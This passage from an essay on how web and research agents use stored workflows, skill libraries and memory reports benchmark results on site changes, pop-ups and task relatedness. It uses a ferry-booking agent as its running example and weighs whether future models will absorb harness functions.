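4. It saves the result as a workflow, which has a short description followed by steps. Each step records the state of the page, the agent's reasoning and the action it took.
5. When a new request arrives, the harness retrieves relevant workflows and adds them to the model's input.

The workflow only guides the model, which still selects each click and can depart from the stored steps if it detects that the page has changed.

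Stored advice can become more sophisticated as an agent works through more tasks. In a web-browsing example from Google Research's *ReasoningBank*, another memory method, the agent's early rules were simple reminders such as "Look for page links". Later rules included preventive checks, such as comparing the task with the page's active filters to avoid working from incomplete data.

A skill library stores code instead of advice. In ASI, a method for learning such skills, a language model turns a successful attempt at a task into a Python function, such as `book_cabin(route, date)`. The model then rewrites the attempt to use the function, and the system checks that the task still succeeds, that the rewritten attempt calls the function, and that each call visibly changes the website. If the function passes, the agent can use it as a single action, alongside ordinary clicks and typing.

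This saves steps, but the tests show only that the function works on the site as it is that day. If the cabins move, the function may click on something that is no longer there. The agent can then go back to ordinary clicks if it notices the error.

### SkillShift-Bench

Chen and colleagues tested how well learned procedures work after a site changes. They set up copies of three web systems: GitLab, which programmers use to manage projects, Magento, which runs online shops, and WordPress, which manages website content. Agents learned skills on one version of each system and then attempted 355 tasks under three kinds of change:

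- Contextual shift replaces the site with another version or theme, which can move pages, menus and controls.
- Perceptual shift changes the layout and the underlying page code, including the labels that a program uses to find a button.
- Execution shift adds pop-up windows that block the page until the agent closes them.

The goal, the relevant products or pages, the functions available and the test of success stay the same throughout. The team compared AWM and ASI with SkillWeaver, which explores a site and practises skills it proposes for itself, and WALT, which converts the site's own functions into tools with fixed inputs. Success rates are percentages averaged over three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5).

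| Condition | AWM | ASI | SkillWeaver | WALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 50.1 | 53.7 | 35.1 | 46.8 |
| Original site, altered layout and code | 43.4 | 48.8 | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| Original site, pop-ups | 22.5 | 24.4 | 15.6 | 25.5 |
| New version | 41.3 | 41.8 | 17.8 | 41.2 |
| New version, altered layout and code | 37.7 | 33.2 | 13.9 | 32.7 |
| New version, pop-ups | 16.9 | 15.8 | 9.7 | 19.1 |

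Moving to a new version of the site lowered the success rates of AWM, ASI and WALT by 6 to 12 points and halved SkillWeaver's. Pop-ups lowered them much more. Having more skills didn't help, since SkillWeaver built the largest libraries, with 18 skills on average, and WALT the smallest, with six.

Outdated skills can explain only a small part of these losses. ASI's agents called a learned skill 0.16 times per task on average. On the new version with pop-ups, they called one 0.05 times per task, and 36% of those calls failed. That is about two failed calls per 100 tasks, but success fell 38 points from the original site. Most of the decline must therefore have come from ordinary clicks and typing, or from the agents' general trouble with pop-ups.

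The team also tried to improve performance without learning new skills. At each step, their method proposes up to two possible actions, which can be learned skills or ordinary clicks. It checks them against what is on the page, scores how feasible they are, and has a language model pick between them. This is called reranking. With GPT-5 mini and ASI's fixed library, it produced these success rates:

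| Condition | ASI | ASI with reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Original site | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Original site, altered layout and code | 53.0 | 57.1 |
| Original site, pop-ups | 26.7 | 33.2 |
| New version | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| New version, altered layout and code | 34.3 | 37.2 |
| New version, pop-ups | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| Average | 37.9 | 41.3 |

Reranking raised success in every condition, but it recovered little of what was lost when the site changed. Without reranking, success was 35 points lower on the new version with pop-ups than on the original site, and reranking regained about 2 of those points. Because it also raised success on the original site, the gap between the easiest and hardest conditions stayed about the same, at 37 points with reranking and 35 without.

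The benefit was larger for AWM on Magento, where average success rose from 28.1% to 36.1%, and smaller when the obstacles kept returning. On the new version of Magento, ASI with reranking completed 8.8% of tasks when a pop-up reappeared after every page change, compared with 18.4% when the pop-up stayed closed.

A theoretical version of the method has an upper bound on its dynamic regret that grows with the number of rounds at the same rate Besbes and colleagues found for bandits. But that version relies on a window of recent observations, and choosing the best window length requires knowing the total amount of change in advance. A booking agent can't know how often ferry companies will redesign their sites.

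Relearning the skills on the new version did not help either. On Magento with pop-ups, agents with a relearned ASI library succeeded on 14.9% of tasks, compared with 16.7% for the old library and 18.4% for the old library with reranking. Repeated runs vary by about as much, so these differences don't establish that relearning is worse. Chen and colleagues argue that no library learned beforehand can anticipate a pop-up that appears only during the task. This seems too strong, because an agent could learn a general routine for closing pop-ups if it encountered some while learning.

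### When memory of earlier tasks helps

A record of past work is useful only if later work has something in common with it. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested this with two kinds of task sequence. Compositional streams were designed so that later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while naive streams did not guarantee this.

Wizwand's page *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, which collects published scores, lists the coding results. ReAct, a basic loop of reasoning and acting, is apparently the comparison without memory.

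| Method | Compositional stream | Naive stream |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| MemProbe | 66.7 | 43.1 |
| ExpRAG | 62.5 | 39.6 |
| ReMem | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| DC-RS | 48.6 | 35.4 |
| LangMem | 44.4 | 39.6 |
| Mem0 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| AWM | 39.6 | 44.5 |

In the naive stream, all seven memory methods scored below ReAct, though some only slightly. In the compositional stream, four scored higher, by as much as 22 points. The best was MemProbe, which Shu and colleagues built to study memory design. It stores past interactions, general insights and skills, and discards experiences that seem unreliable.

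Other results were more mixed. On simulated science experiments in a naive stream, Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream* lists success rates of 66.7% for MemProbe and 64.4% for ReAct. ReMem scored lower than ReAct, and ExpRAG scored lower than ReAct on one measure but higher on another. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields, found that working through them in sequence generally improved performance, but the gains varied widely across models and fields.

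A ferry booking agent's tasks are probably closer to the compositional stream, because its traveller uses the same few sites and every booking involves dates, fares and payment. An agent that handled unrelated requests would gain less from memory and be more likely to retrieve something misleading.

### Agents that keep their workspace

A more basic form of memory is to keep everything from earlier tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* tested five agents on sequences of three to five related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. In one condition, the agent kept its conversation, files, code and results from one problem to the next, while in the other it started each problem afresh.

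Keeping the workspace mainly saved time. Kimi K3 reached its first valid solution in 9.5 minutes on average, compared with 18.7 minutes after a reset. A quarter of the way through, the best solutions from agents that kept their workspace led by 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points.

Only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better results when it kept its workspace, by 7.6 points on average. Most of that gain came from two of the nine groups of problems, and its median gain was 1.3 points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two agents that did best after a reset, ended slightly worse on average when they kept their workspace.

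The researchers ran a smaller experiment on energy forecasting to test whether the content of the memory mattered. Every agent started afresh and received summary cards from earlier tasks in the same sequence, cards from unrelated tasks, or no cards. Compared with no cards, relevant cards improved Sonnet's final score by 14.7 points and unrelated cards by 14.9. GPT-5.4 gained 5.0 and 4.8 points, respectively. With only four tasks per agent, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that some of the benefit came from something other than the specific lessons, perhaps from general advice about how to work.

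Relevant lessons can also make an agent's results worse. On one task, Sonnet received 21 cards that closely matched the problem and settled on the kind of model they recommended. It had a valid solution after 9.2 minutes, compared with 21.4 minutes when it received unrelated cards. But with the unrelated cards, it explored more widely and reached a lower final error, 0.543 instead of 0.588.

Opus 5 drew a sensible lesson from a failure and then applied it too broadly. It started one task with a large experiment that was still running at the deadline, so it submitted nothing. It then wrote itself a rule to produce a valid solution within about three minutes, before any tuning. On a later task it trained a simple model on part of the data, made two valid submissions and finished with a score of 0.978, where 1 is perfect. The agent that started afresh made eight submissions and scored 0.998.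 Other programs were running on the same computer, which may explain some of the difference in speed, but Opus 5's choices were also cautious.

The booking agent could make the same kind of mistake. After missing a cabin once, it might save a rule to check for cabins after payment on every ferry site. On a site that sells them before payment, it would then pay first and look for the cabin too late. A safer note would include the company, the date and an instruction to check the current page.

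Agents can also test a new rule before keeping it. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, a report from the company RELAI, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that repeatedly revise an agent to improve its performance. The improvements built on one another only when the process included regression control, which guards against breaking what already worked. Without it, the programs could adopt shortcuts that failed on other tasks.

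### Whether models will absorb the harness

The main objection to premise 4 is that models keep taking over work that harnesses used to do. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, began as a technique outside researchers used to prompt GPT-3. OpenAI later developed the idea internally and released o1, a model trained to reason this way without special prompting. The ARC Prize Foundation expects the best general ideas from today's harnesses to become part of models too.

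SkillsBench provides some evidence of absorption. The six combinations with the highest success rates without skills gained an average of 13.4 points with skills, while the other twelve gained 18.2. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.7% without skills and Opus 4.7 scored 42.1%, but Opus 4.8 gained less from skills, so the two finished only a point apart. Skills also helped least in mathematics and software engineering, which Li and colleagues attribute to stronger coverage of these fields in pretraining.

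However, absorption was far from complete. GPT-5.5 had the highest success rates without skills, and adding skills still raised them by 15.8 points in one harness and 19.7 in the other. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least, so a model seems to need some ability before it can use a written procedure well. Current models are stronger than any of these and may need fewer written procedures.

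As models improve, outdated instructions also become more costly relative to none. Suppose an agent succeeds on a share *b* of tasks without a stored skill. With the skill, it succeeds on a share *s*₁ if the skill is still valid and *s*₀ if it is outdated. If the skill is valid with probability *q*, using it pays when

*q* *s*₁ + (1 − *q*) *s*₀ > *b*, or equivalently *q* > (*b* − *s*₀) / (*s*₁ − *s*₀).

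Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with a valid skill (*s*₁) and 30% of the time with an invalid one (*s*₀). If it succeeds 50% of the time without the skill, it should use the skill when the chance that the skill is still valid is above one in three. For a better model that succeeds 80% of the time without the skill, that chance has to exceed five in six. If the better model also recovers more often from bad instructions, raising *s*₀ to 60%, the chance has to exceed only two in three.

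Defenders of premise 4 can reply that some information exists only at deployment. Developers can't train a model on a traveller's account number, her dislike of night crossings or a redesign that went live yesterday, so even a perfect learner would lack these facts at release.

This is a strong argument for giving the agent access to new information, but a weaker one for storing it. The agent can discover yesterday's redesign by reading the site, so a note about it only saves time and prevents mistakes. The traveller's dislike of night crossings isn't on any ferry site, so if she mentioned it in March, the agent can act on it in June only if there is a record of it or she says it again.

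A better model can't supply its own permissions either. The traveller decides whether the agent may spend 500 euros without asking. A limit on her card enforces that decision even if the model misunderstands it, which is a reason to keep such a check however capable the model becomes.

### Training models to use memory and tools

Training and added structure can also work together. Let *m* stand for the agent's stored notes. The model chooses actions with probability π_θ(*a* | *h*, *m*), and after task *k* it rewrites its notes:

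*m*ₖ = *u*_θ(*m*ₖ₋₁, *h*ₖ).

Developers can then train the weights θ to maximize the total expected score over a sequence of tasks,

𝔼[ *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*_K ],

where *R*ₖ is the score on task *k*. A note about where a company sells cabins does nothing for the booking the agent has just finished, but it raises the score on the next one, so training rewards the agent for writing it. This resembles AdA's training, with whole tasks in place of repeated trials and written notes in place of the network's own memory. The weights hold the skill of taking and using notes, while the notes hold the facts, which can change after release.

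Training of this kind might correct some of the weaknesses above. For example, it would penalize an agent for applying an old lesson where it didn't fit, if the training sequences included such cases. If every site stayed the same, training would give the agent no reason to treat its notes as possibly outdated.

Developers already do parts of this, as with Deep Research and *OpenForgeRL*. An agent trained this way has both a broadly trained policy and added structure, so its success would not show which of the two to credit in premise 4.

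Such training would also give the agent something new to depend on, like BabyAI's list of valid actions in the experiments by Xi and colleagues. A booking agent trained with one note format could have similar trouble if its developers changed the format, even if every ferry site stayed the same.
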